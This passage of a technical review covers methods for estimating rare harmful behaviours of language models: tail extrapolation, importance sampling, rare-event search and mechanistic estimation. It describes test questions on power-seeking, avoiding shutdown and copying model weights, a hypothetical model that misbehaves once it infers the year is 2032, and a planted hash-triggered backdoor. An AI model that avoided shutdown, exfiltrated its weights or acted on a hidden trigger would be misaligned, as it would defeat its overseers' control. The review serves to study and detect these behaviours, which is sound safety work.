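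They show that this pushes forecasts upward on average when the tester uses ten points and these plotting positions. Other positions would remove the average bias without any new data, though the random scatter would remain. Some overestimation may be welcome in a safety test, but its size depends on the shape of the tail and the length of the forecast, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed safety margin.

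### Why the normal curve lost

The log-normal baseline estimates its mean and standard deviation from every score. Most scores come from ordinary queries that are nowhere close to producing the behaviour, so the baseline fits those queries well but may fit the ten highest scores badly.

Suppose the median elicitation probability in the invented case is 10⁻⁸. A normal curve that matches this median and the top-1% value of 10⁻⁴ forecasts an elicitation probability of 0.6% for the worst of 100,000 queries, compared with 2% from the straight line. For the worst of a million queries, the curve forecasts 1.1% and the line 5.4%.

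If the line is right, the normal curve is about five times too low at a million queries, but its error in behaviour frequency is far larger. On the line, one query in a million has an elicitation probability of at least 5.4%. On the normal curve, only about one in three billion does, which makes the frequency some 3,000 times too low. The results show the same pattern, with the baseline off by about two orders of magnitude for worst-query risk and three or four for behaviour frequency.

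Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets roughly halves the Gumbel-tail method's error in behaviour frequency, from 0.80 to 0.38, so much of that error comes from chance in which queries the evaluation includes. The log-normal method's error falls only from 3.66 to 3.45. That error is systematic and grows with more evaluation queries.

The Gumbel-tail method outperformed the simplest baseline on these tasks, though it is also fairly simple. Both methods fit two parameters, and the Gumbel-tail method uses only ten data points. The methods differ in both the data they use and the tail shape they assume, and the experiments don't test these differences separately. A normal curve fitted only to the highest scores might have closed some of the gap.

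### Repeated sampling

To get closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues also measured elicitation probabilities by sampling responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 responses per query and measured the share that contained the key word. Where fewer than ten queries had produced a response containing it, they drew 500 per query instead. They excluded any substance for which at least one of the first 100 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more, and made forecasts for deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

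The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. (The paper gives the average absolute error as 0.172 in one place and 0.12 in another.) This isn't comparable with the much larger error of 1.67 in the main tests, because the probabilities here cover a narrower range. With 100 responses, the smallest nonzero probability a tester can measure is 1%, so worst-query values fall within two powers of ten. In the main tests, the probability of the fixed sentence could be many orders of magnitude lower.

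The log-normal baseline could not run on this data because too many queries had no hits. Jones and colleagues instead used a simpler baseline, which takes the highest value in the evaluation as the forecast and had a log error of 0.47. This baseline shows how much the extrapolation adds to what the tester has already seen, and it would have been useful in the other experiments too.

In tests where every evaluation query was below 0.5 but at least one deployment query was above it, the Gumbel-tail method correctly forecast a value above 0.5 in 75% of cases. Without knowing how often it also forecast a value above 0.5 for deployments that stayed below it, a developer can't tell how much to trust a warning.

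Sampling also has some of the same problem as counting rare outputs directly. The fit needs ten queries with measurable elicitation probabilities, but if the true values are around 10⁻⁶, a hundred responses per query will probably contain no examples of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on unpromising queries or using importance sampling on the responses. Angell and colleagues' method for single queries could also help.

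### Misaligned choices

Another set of tests covers misaligned choices made without an attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 107 multiple-choice questions with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), an update of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question offers one acceptable action and one that involves seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The updated model also generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up an assistant for a job such as sales or legal advice. Each system prompt is treated as a query, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the model being tested picks the misaligned answer.

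For worst-query risk on single questions, the Gumbel-tail method had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. These averages include questions that needed no forecast because some system prompt in the evaluation had already pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. Without those questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a narrower gap.

Jones and colleagues also combined the answers to ten questions at a time, for example by averaging their probabilities. The baseline then had the lower absolute error (0.056 against 0.073), but the Gumbel-tail method still had the lower log error (0.10 against 0.14). The Gumbel-tail method's advantage was again largest for behaviour frequency, where its log error was 1.05 against the baseline's 4.10. Jones and colleagues warn that the model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect its behaviour on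 open-ended prompts.

### Choosing between red-teaming models

In the last application, a red-teamer wants to find the query with the highest elicitation probability and must choose between generating queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Sonnet's queries may be better, but Jones and colleagues assume that each costs 10 to 100 times as much. The red-teamer tries 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, extrapolates both lines and spends the budget on the model with the higher forecast.

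The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that wins more often would have been right in 54%. The difference is about 20 settings, and many settings probably share queries, so this is weak evidence that the forecasts help. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues don't give this figure for the simple rule, so it's unclear how much of the 79% is due to forecasting.

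They also found that their forecasts were slightly too high here, and that the excess grew the further they extrapolated. The plotting bias that Schwarzer and Niekum describe follows the same pattern.

### How far the forecasts reach

In all these experiments, the deployment is at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. Jones and colleagues could not test larger deployments because they needed to measure the actual outcome. They expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of queries, which they say requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

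That seems optimistic. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, when it was fitted over only one. If the top-0.1% value in the invented case had been half or twice as large, the worst-query forecast for a million queries would be 1.4% or 15% instead of 5%. The forecast share of queries that fail at least half the time would range from one in 3 × 10¹⁵ to one in 400 million. A ten-point fit is steadier than a line through two points, but the highest few scores still have a lot of influence. Jones and colleagues call this sensitivity a weakness and suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which their forecasts lack.

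They also don't account for distribution shift. They hope that queries from past use or a beta test will represent future queries for many kinds of risk, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use models in new ways as capabilities change. Continuous monitoring could help, because a developer could refit the line as new queries arrive and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk.

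Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI provide some evidence on this hope in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. After GPT-5.4's release, they compared these rates with those in real use. Changes in users' conversations from one model to the next caused less error than flaws in the simulation, such as unrealistic tools. Without those flaws, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

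This supports using past queries to predict fairly common misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about extreme queries, because two query distributions can be almost identical overall and still have very different tails. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this with a constructed example.

### Follow-up work since 2025

Jones and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and later studies have mostly changed the method as well as the models. Schwarzer and Niekum come closest to an independent test, applying the same fit to open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but not to the largest commercial ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, but they use a form of multilevel splitting instead of a fitted line.

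Williams and colleagues also forecast without tail extrapolation, using the measured rate as the prediction. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and they propose that developers publish such predictions in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. The threshold they set in advance for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or one response in 33,000. Direct counting, like all naive sampling, needs too many samples to measure much rarer behaviours, so a developer would still need to extrapolate or use a rare-event method for those.

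Pernice and Aranguri argue in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the power law may reflect how harmful the dataset's queries are more than the model's own randomness, because each point on the line is a different query. The red-teaming experiment supports them, since Haiku's queries and Sonnet's give different lines for the same target behaviour. This doesn't invalidate a forecast for queries from the same source, because the spread of queries is part of the deployment risk. But the fitted line describes a model together with a particular source of queries, so a developer who expects different users has to fit it again.

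## What changes when the rare event is a whole response instead of one token?

Wu and Hilton can tell from a single token whether their target event has occurred. Several studies from 2026 instead estimate the probability that a complete response has some property, such as being harmful, hard to read or extremely long. These studies need a way to judge whether each response has the property. Reference probabilities also take more compute to estimate, because each sample can require thousands of model runs instead of one.

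The table compares four earlier studies with a new one, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | What is random | What decides if the event occurred | Reference for checking the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | Response to a fixed prompt | A formula | 4.2 million samples |
| Angell and colleagues | Response to a fixed query | A judge model | 10,000 samples per query |
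| Nazeri and colleagues | Response to a fixed prompt | Mostly a keyword list | None, because the bound has a proof |
| Eshra and colleagues | Mainly the prompt | A formula | Naive sampling in four settings |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Response to a fixed prompt | A judge model | 100,000 samples per prompt |

### Importance sampling over whole responses

Angell and colleagues sample responses from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. They alter the copy with activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it generates text.

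A harmful response's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This ratio is a product with one factor per token, so small differences compound. If each token of a 200-token response is 5% less likely under the original model than under the copy, the weight is about 0.000035. If each is 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000. An average over such weights can depend almost entirely on one or two samples.

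To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the copy's token probabilities with the original model's, which caps each factor. In an even blend, no token can more than double the weight. They also use the copy only for the first part of the response. The original model generates the rest, where every factor is 1. If the switch comes after 20 tokens and each factor before it differs from 1 by 5%, the weight stays between about 0.36 and 2.7, however long the response is.

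A trial on 10% of the queries determines the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, which are then the same for all queries. The trial generates responses with a random mix of settings. The chosen settings are the ones that make the trial's harmful responses most likely, with more weight on responses that the original model is more likely to produce.

The main test used the 313 harmful requests and five models from their repeated-sampling experiment. A model trained to grade such answers scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 naive samples. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 naive samples would give an estimate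 of zero about 95% of the time. The reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in samples, because blending requires running both versions of the model for every token.

They also tried importance sampling on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 questions per behavior and two models. It was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the failure was rarest.

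The reference values are unreliable at low probabilities. One hit in 10,000 samples gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also leaves out queries with no hits in the 10,000 samples, which biases the reference values upward at the bottom of the range, as ARC's cutoff does. For example, if a query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ gets any hits, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

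Some published estimates are far below that range. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², but for one of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 300 million times higher. Direct sampling can check only the higher estimate. A tiny estimate may mean that harmful responses are that rare, or that the steered copy missed the more likely harmful responses and produced only ones the original model would hardly ever give. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, but for one rewording it was 14%.

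There is better evidence for the general finding that rewording a request can change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary samples for each original and for its rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of these rewordings, and Phi-4 did so for 5% and 31%. The rewordings came from another language model that had only been asked to paraphrase, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting how often the model will fail when users phrase the request in their own way.

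They therefore also predicted the worst query in a new set, using 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the split was random, so almost every new query had a rewording of the same request in the evaluation set. The method also uses the measured distribution of query risks directly, without Anthropic's Gumbel-tail fit, so it cannot predict a query worse than any already measured.

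### Working towards an extreme score

Steering requires access to the model's weights and a direction that makes the event common. If the event is a numerical score crossing an extreme threshold, an estimator can instead approach it gradually, because a response can come close to the threshold without reaching it.

Dorman and colleagues study rare whole responses with TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They give it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and ask how often the next 100 tokens make the text very hard to read. They measure readability with the automated readability index, a standard formula that combines average word length and average sentence length. They also analyze the log-probability of the continuation.

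Their sampling method, transition path sampling, comes from statistical physics. It starts with one continuation, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the result. The aim is to draw each continuation x in proportion to

p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)),

where p(x) is its probability under the model, φ(x) is its score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. ARC's MHIS uses a proposal of the same form, with the target token's logit in place of the score. Since the model writes the new ending itself, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule if the length is fixed and every cut point is equally likely. Only the change in score matters. With λ = −1, for example, the method always accepts an ending that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it by 2 about 14% of the time.

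Dorman and colleagues run this walk at ten strengths of bias in each direction, so that the samples range from ordinary to extreme scores. They combine these with 200,000 ordinary samples using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a technique from computational chemistry. The more the biased runs oversample a score, the less weight this technique gives to each sample with that score. It also estimates the unknown scaling constants for all the runs together.

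They compared the result with 4.2 million naive samples, which took about the same number of generated tokens. Naive sampling produced few or no continuations with the most extreme scores. The biased runs produced many, gave much narrower confidence intervals, and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower.

The naive samples provide no reference that far into the tail, so the evidence for accuracy is indirect. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly as much as their own size. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They also capped the readability score at 15, partly because the walk rarely left a few continuations with very high scores and high probabilities.

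RareTrap, a method from Eshra and colleagues, randomizes the prompt instead. It draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and uses them to calculate a point for each position in a 40-token prompt. Each position gets the token whose vector in a small "surrogate" model is closest to its point. This gives a well-defined distribution over prompts, although the prompts are mostly strings of unrelated tokens. The ten open-weight models used greedy decoding, so the prompt fully determines the response. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used their normal random sampling, so their figures reflect randomness in both the prompt and the response.

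RareTrap estimates the probability of responses of at least 20,000 tokens and of responses that are almost entirely repetition, using a form of multilevel splitting. It runs 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses, which set a new threshold. It then makes small changes to those prompts to get 900 more samples that pass the threshold, and repeats the process. For OLMo-3-7B, the length thresholds were 479 and then 992 tokens, and 38.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%, from 2,800 model runs.

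RareTrap stops after 200 prompts if at least 20 of them produce the event, and reports the fraction that did, which is just naive sampling. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. For example, Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only to events this common.

The rarest event in the main results was a response of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with an estimated probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,700 runs. Naive sampling would average about one hit in the same number of runs, so RareTrap meaningfully reduces the number of runs needed, but the event is thousands of times more common than most of ARC's targets. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%. In nearly all of those responses, hidden reasoning used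 up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with naive sampling in four settings, running RareTrap five times in each. In every setting, its average estimate was within the 95% confidence interval from naive sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy for rarer events.

The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. Changing it altered the probability for the same model and event by a factor of up to about 60. This difference arises because each surrogate defines a different input distribution, not because of estimation error. Readers can therefore use the figures to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but not to predict how often real users will see the behaviour, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge.

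### Proven lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by adding up exact probabilities. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model gives the probability of every branch. If a partial response already counts as harmful and nothing added later can change this, the whole probability of reaching it is part of p, the total probability of harm. If a search finds two such partial responses on separate branches, with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷, p must be at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. This lower bound is valid even if the search is unreliable, since missing a branch only makes the bound lower.

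To find harmful branches quickly, the method extends partial responses that are fairly likely and whose activations point in a direction associated with harmful answers. The proof requires counting each branch only once. But the printed pseudocode for the second half of the search never removes a harmful response after counting it, so a literal implementation could count it again.

In one test on Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, the method gave a proven lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful response, using about a thousand tokens. Naive sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful responses and gave a 95% upper bound of 5.2%. On a different prompt with Phi-4, the lower bound was 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper bound was 26.4%.

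Naive sampling looks especially poor here because the budget is so small. The upper bounds imply that a thousand tokens were enough for about 11 to 95 responses. A larger budget would quickly lower the upper bounds, but it would still not produce a positive lower bound for events this rare.

A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. In the Llama test, the true probability could be anywhere from 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ to about 5%, a range of more than 100,000 to one. A lower bound of zero would be no more reassuring, because the search might have missed the harmful responses. A developer who wants to claim that harm occurs less than once in a million responses needs an upper bound of 10⁻⁶. In principle, the developer could get one from the same tree by subtracting the total probability of finished harmless responses from 1. But those responses would have to cover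 99.9999% of the probability, which is usually spread over far too many texts to list.

### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Pernice and Aranguri also use an altered model, but they don't convert its responses back to the original. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, mixes the logits of the original model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests before drawing each token. The mixing parameter α ranges from 0 for the altered model to 1 for the original. They measure how often the mixed models comply with a request at values of α where compliance is common, then extend the trend to α = 1.

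The method assumes that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls linearly as α rises. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, each further step of 0.1 divides it by ten, so the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 10⁻⁵.

The method first samples ten responses at each value of α, starting at 0.95 and moving down in steps of 0.05 until at least half comply. It then works back towards the original with 13 to 100 responses per step, stops when none comply, and fits the line to the measured rates.

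With so few responses, the forecast can be very uncertain. If two out of 100 responses had complied at α = 0.7 instead of one, the forecast in the example would be 16 times higher, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Fitting more points reduces this problem. The stopping rule may also push forecasts upward, because the fit leaves out points with no hits. When the true rate is 0.3%, for example, there is a 26% chance of at least one hit in 100 responses, and the fit then includes a rate of 1% or more.

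The line need not be straight in general. The logarithm of any one fixed response's probability bends downward as α rises, so a line fitted at low α would overestimate that probability under the original model. The compliance rate adds up the probabilities of many responses, and the logarithm of the total can bend upward. Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an observation that may not hold in other settings.

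The test of Logit Path Extrapolation measures how well a method ranks requests by their probability of compliance. It started with 200 harmful requests, kept those with no compliant answer in 100 samples, and split them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 samples. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the group with compliance gets a higher estimate than one from the group without. Logit Path Extrapolation matched naive sampling's score with up to 30 times fewer samples. But multiplying every estimate by 1,000 wouldn't change the score, so the result doesn't show that the estimates are close to the true probabilities.

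The method also beat a simple version of importance sampling that drew whole responses directly from the altered model. That version lacked the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method is better than theirs.

### How errors by the judge limit the estimates

When another language model judges which responses are harmful, its mistakes limit how rare an event the estimate can measure. Suppose a model gives a harmful response one time in a million, and the judge catches every harmful response but also flags one harmless response in 10,000. Out of ten million responses, the judge would flag about ten harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones, giving an estimate of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times too high. More samples would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true rate of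 10⁻⁶.

In general, if the judge catches a fraction s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

s · p + f · (1 − p).

Missed cases usually matter less than false alarms. A judge that misses half of the harmful responses only halves the first term, which is a small error when p is uncertain by a factor of ten. Missed cases matter more if the judge misses almost all of a model's harmful responses, a possibility that Angell and colleagues raise.

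Subtracting the false alarms is hard because the tester in the example would need to know their rate to within about 1%. That would take about 10,000 false alarms from 100 million responses known to be harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible but don't measure how often theirs flags a harmless response.

Checking against brute force doesn't reveal the judge's mistakes either, because Angell and colleagues and Pernice and Aranguri each use one judge for both their estimates and their reference values. Agreement between the two shows that the estimator correctly predicts how often the judge will flag a response, whether or not the judge is right.

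Importance sampling may miss these errors when the sample is small. Suppose half of the steered copy's responses are harmful, with weights of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁶. A false alarm is likely to be an ordinary response that the original model gives often, so its weight could be around 1, and a single one among 1,000 samples would raise the estimate to 10⁻³. Most tests of that size might contain no such false alarm and give an estimate close to the true rate, even though the estimator would converge to 10⁻⁴ with enough samples. This may also be why some estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far below any false-alarm rate that anyone could verify.

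Importance sampling makes it practical for people to check the judge's decisions. In the example, naive sampling needs ten million responses to collect ten harmful ones, and someone would then have to pick them out from about 1,010 flagged responses. With the steered copy, a reviewer could read all of the roughly 500 flagged responses from 1,000 samples, starting with those with the largest weights. This would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed.

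False alarms affect Logit Path Extrapolation less, because it fits its line to rates between 1% and 50%, where an error of one in 10,000 hardly matters. They affect its reference values more. At that error rate, the judge would flag about ten harmless responses in every 100,000, which would put practically every request in the group with compliance. Pernice and Aranguri found requests with no flagged responses, so their judge must be more accurate than that on at least those requests. But even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would put about 63% of the requests that got only harmless responses in the wrong group.

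A formula or keyword list gives the same answer every time, but it may not match what the tester cares about. Some of the texts that Dorman and colleagues found to be least readable, by the formula's score, were about a character whose name repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The formula treats the name as a very long word and therefore as a sign of advanced prose. The keyword lists that Nazeri and colleagues use would count a refusal that mentions a listed word, and their proof applies to outputs that contain listed words rather than to harmful outputs. Such mismatches are probably most common in the tail, because a search for extreme scores also finds the texts on which the score works worst.

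### Which methods have to find the event?

Five estimators are search-based, though they search in different places. Importance sampling with a steered model needs harmful responses among its samples, transition path sampling needs continuations with scores in the range of interest, RareTrap needs prompts that reach the final threshold, and the tree search needs at least one harmful branch. These four return zero if they find none, as does Weighted Ensemble, from Liu and colleagues. The tree search returned zero for Phi-4 at its lowest temperature.

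Logit Path Extrapolation is the only one of these methods that extrapolates. It also needs positive examples, but only from the mixed models, so the original model never has to fail during the test. If fewer than two of the mixed models give a compliant answer, the method cannot fit a line and returns a default of 10⁻⁶. This happened for fewer than one request in 100.

Pernice and Aranguri fit a line across models for one request, whereas Anthropic fits one across queries for one model. They regard the two approaches as complementary. A tester could use Pernice and Aranguri's method to estimate each query's elicitation probability, then fit Anthropic's line to those estimates, although any error in the first extrapolation would carry over into the second.

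Each of these methods needs positive examples, a fitted trend, or both. For single tokens, QLD needs neither. It can recombine activations instead, because the final activations fully determine which token has the highest logit. Whether a response is harmful depends on hundreds of tokens, each of which changes the activations for the next. A similar method for whole responses would have to model all those steps together, as well as the judge that evaluates the result.

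## When do search and extrapolation fail, and what could replace them?

Search-based estimators work only if they find the target event, and tail extrapolation works only if the evaluation queries show some sign of it. Whether these conditions hold depends less on how rare the event is than on what produces it inside the model, so both approaches can succeed on one event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ and fail on another that is equally rare.

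### An output that nobody can find

A small change turns Wu and Hilton's hash example into something like a benchmark task. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 code of its input, and the target event is a code that begins with 29 zero bits. If the bits behave like fair coin flips, the probability is 2⁻²⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is within ARC's range. But changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole code, so gradients can't be used to tell which change would help. Nobody knows a way to find such inputs that is much faster than trying them at random, and Bitcoin mining depends on this. An estimator with 65,536 tries has about a 0.012% chance of finding one, so ITGIS and MHIS would almost always return zero, even though the probability is easy to calculate from the coin-flip assumption.

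Wu and Hilton conclude that, in general, importance sampling is at least as hard as the search for bad inputs in adversarial training. They developed activation extrapolation as a method that could work when this search fails. QLD could work here if the separate bits of the code were still present in the final activations, because recombining samples could then produce 29 zeros. It would fail if an earlier layer had already reduced the bits to a single yes-or-no signal, because none of the 65,536 samples would contain a yes to recombine.

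The SHA-256 example proves that an event's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an instance of the event is infeasible. It isn't evidence of how often this happens in trained models, and nobody expects a language model to learn SHA-256 by accident.

### A model that changes in 2032

Hilton's more realistic example is a model that infers the current year from every input. It behaves exactly as its developers want when the inferred year is before 2032, but does something completely different once the inferred year is 2032.

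To trigger the change, a search has to produce a document that convinces the model. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model can notice that the rest of the article doesn't fit. This kind of search should get harder as models get better at spotting forgeries, whereas a hash function is equally hard to invert whatever the model's skill. A gradient search might still find a nonsense string that sets off the same internal signal. But importance sampling also needs examples that are representative of how the event would really happen, and a few nonsense strings would not be.

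### The route that the proposal misses

Search can also fail after finding thousands of positive examples. In the four-token example, a proposal built around AAAA almost always misses the equally likely BBBB, so the estimate is half the true probability.

A factor-of-two error would hardly matter on ARC's benchmark, but the error can be much larger. Suppose B makes up 3% of tokens under the original distribution instead of 1%. BBBB then has a probability of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, 81 times that of AAAA. If the proposal still gives half of its probability to A and divides the rest among the other tokens in their original proportions, it has only about a 0.3% chance of producing BBBB in 65,536 draws. The tester would nearly always report 10⁻⁸ when the true probability is 82 times higher. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the results would agree.

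One common precaution is to draw half of the inputs from the original distribution. This caps every weight at 2, which limits how much a chance BBBB can distort the estimate, but a single one would still raise the estimate from 10⁻⁸ to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, some 35 times the true probability. The precaution also barely helps to find BBBB, as the chance of seeing it rises only to about 3%. Starting several searches from different places is more likely to work, but the tester still can't know when they have found every important route.

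### One query in a million

Tail extrapolation doesn't need to find a failure, but it assumes that the worst queries in deployment continue a trend among the worst queries in the evaluation. A single unusual kind of query can break this assumption.

Suppose almost all queries come from a smooth population that the Gumbel-tail line fits exactly. The top 1% of these queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴⁰, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻³⁰. But one query in a million triggers the behaviour every time. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one of these rare queries. In the other 99.9% of cases, the ten highest scores and the forecast are the same as they would be if the rare queries didn't exist.

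| Queries n | Forecast of Q(n) | True Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about the same |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

A deployment with a billion queries would contain about 1,000 that are certain to fail, but the forecast failure probability for its worst query is one in 200,000. The error in behaviour frequency is larger. On the fitted line, the frequency of queries that fail at least half the time is about one in 10¹⁹, which is too low by a factor of ten trillion.

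Fitting a different curve wouldn't help, because the data include none of the extra queries. A tester would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of including one, and by then would probably see the failure directly. Pernice and Aranguri's extrapolation across mixed models has the same limitation, because it gives estimates only for requests the tester already has.

Extrapolation could work if failures became gradually more likely as queries more closely resembled the trigger. If Hilton's model sometimes misbehaved when it was only partly confident that the year was 2032, the more convincing documents in an evaluation would have higher elicitation probabilities, and extrapolating that trend might predict the full failure. But extrapolation would fail if the model switched sharply at a high level of confidence, because documents just below the threshold would look as safe as the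 less convincing ones.

### Estimates from the network's internals

Hilton hopes that an estimator with access to the model's internals could find the branch that leads to the bad behaviour without needing an input that activates it. Randomising the doubtful details of a forged newspaper, as he suggested for distribution shift, would make this easier.

He imagines an estimator that finds three neurons, one that responds to the president's name and two that respond to further details, and works out from the weights that the model misbehaves if all three fire at once. Suppose each neuron fires on one randomised document in 1,000. In a test of 65,536 documents, each fires about 66 times, but the chance that all three fire together on any document is only about 0.007%. Multiplying the three measured rates gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of roughly 20%, even though no document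 in the test triggered the behaviour.

The calculation requires the three neurons to fire independently. Randomising each detail separately ensures this if each neuron depends on a different detail. It would not be enough if a neuron depended on how the details relate, such as whether the finance minister belongs to the president's party.

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* has a similar example with smaller probabilities. A catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC says that sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the conditions separately takes about three million. Three million is too few for a reliable answer. With a million samples per condition, each condition is expected to occur only once, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one never occurs, which makes the estimate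 zero. A hundred times as many samples would reduce the error to about 17% and would still be billions of times fewer than 10¹⁸.

According to Hilton, an estimator of this kind might handle distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, a tester might worry that a model misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with a long string of zeros. The tester could specify the distribution of all such inputs without being able to produce one, and the estimator would have to calculate what the model does on them. The tester would still need to suspect the right trigger.

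### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture is the matching sampling principle. In Hilton's informal version, if random sampling can estimate some mathematical quantity, a mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate it just as well.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic algorithm must derive its answer from the structure of the network. Suppose a function takes n bits as input, and a simple argument about its structure suggests that its average output is 0. An algorithm then runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, by assuming the 100 inputs are typical. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would behave like those 100. To give 1, it would need an explanation of why the function always returns 1.

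In the more precise version of the principle, the estimator has to calculate a network's average output, given the network's parameters and an explanation of its structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of parameters. In the time that N runs of the network would take, the estimator must achieve an expected squared error no larger than that of an average over N samples. ARC also requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

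ARC argues for the principle by claiming that every pattern sampling can detect has a source. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. If correlations inside the circuit cause it, an explanation can describe them. The difference might instead be an accident. For example, perhaps only the first ten input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

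The estimator needs the explanation because some structure can't feasibly be found afterwards. Hilton's example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted by someone. Suppose inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and a model misbehaves only if the SHA-256 hash of the input matches a hash stored in its weights. If someone produced the stored value by hashing a 100-bit string, that string sets off the misbehaviour. If the stored value is random bits, almost certainly no input does. Nobody can tell from the weights which model they have, but whoever planted the trigger could explain it by giving the 100-bit string.

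For a trained network, ARC therefore wants a second algorithm to watch the training and build the explanation as the structure forms, using about as much computation as the training itself. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation. If training tried many random networks and kept an unusually unlucky one, for example, the explanation could include this fact but not justify it. ARC also considers a version with checkable explanations, but that version would allow the estimator to run longer by a factor of the number of parameters, and ARC doesn't expect it to be feasible.

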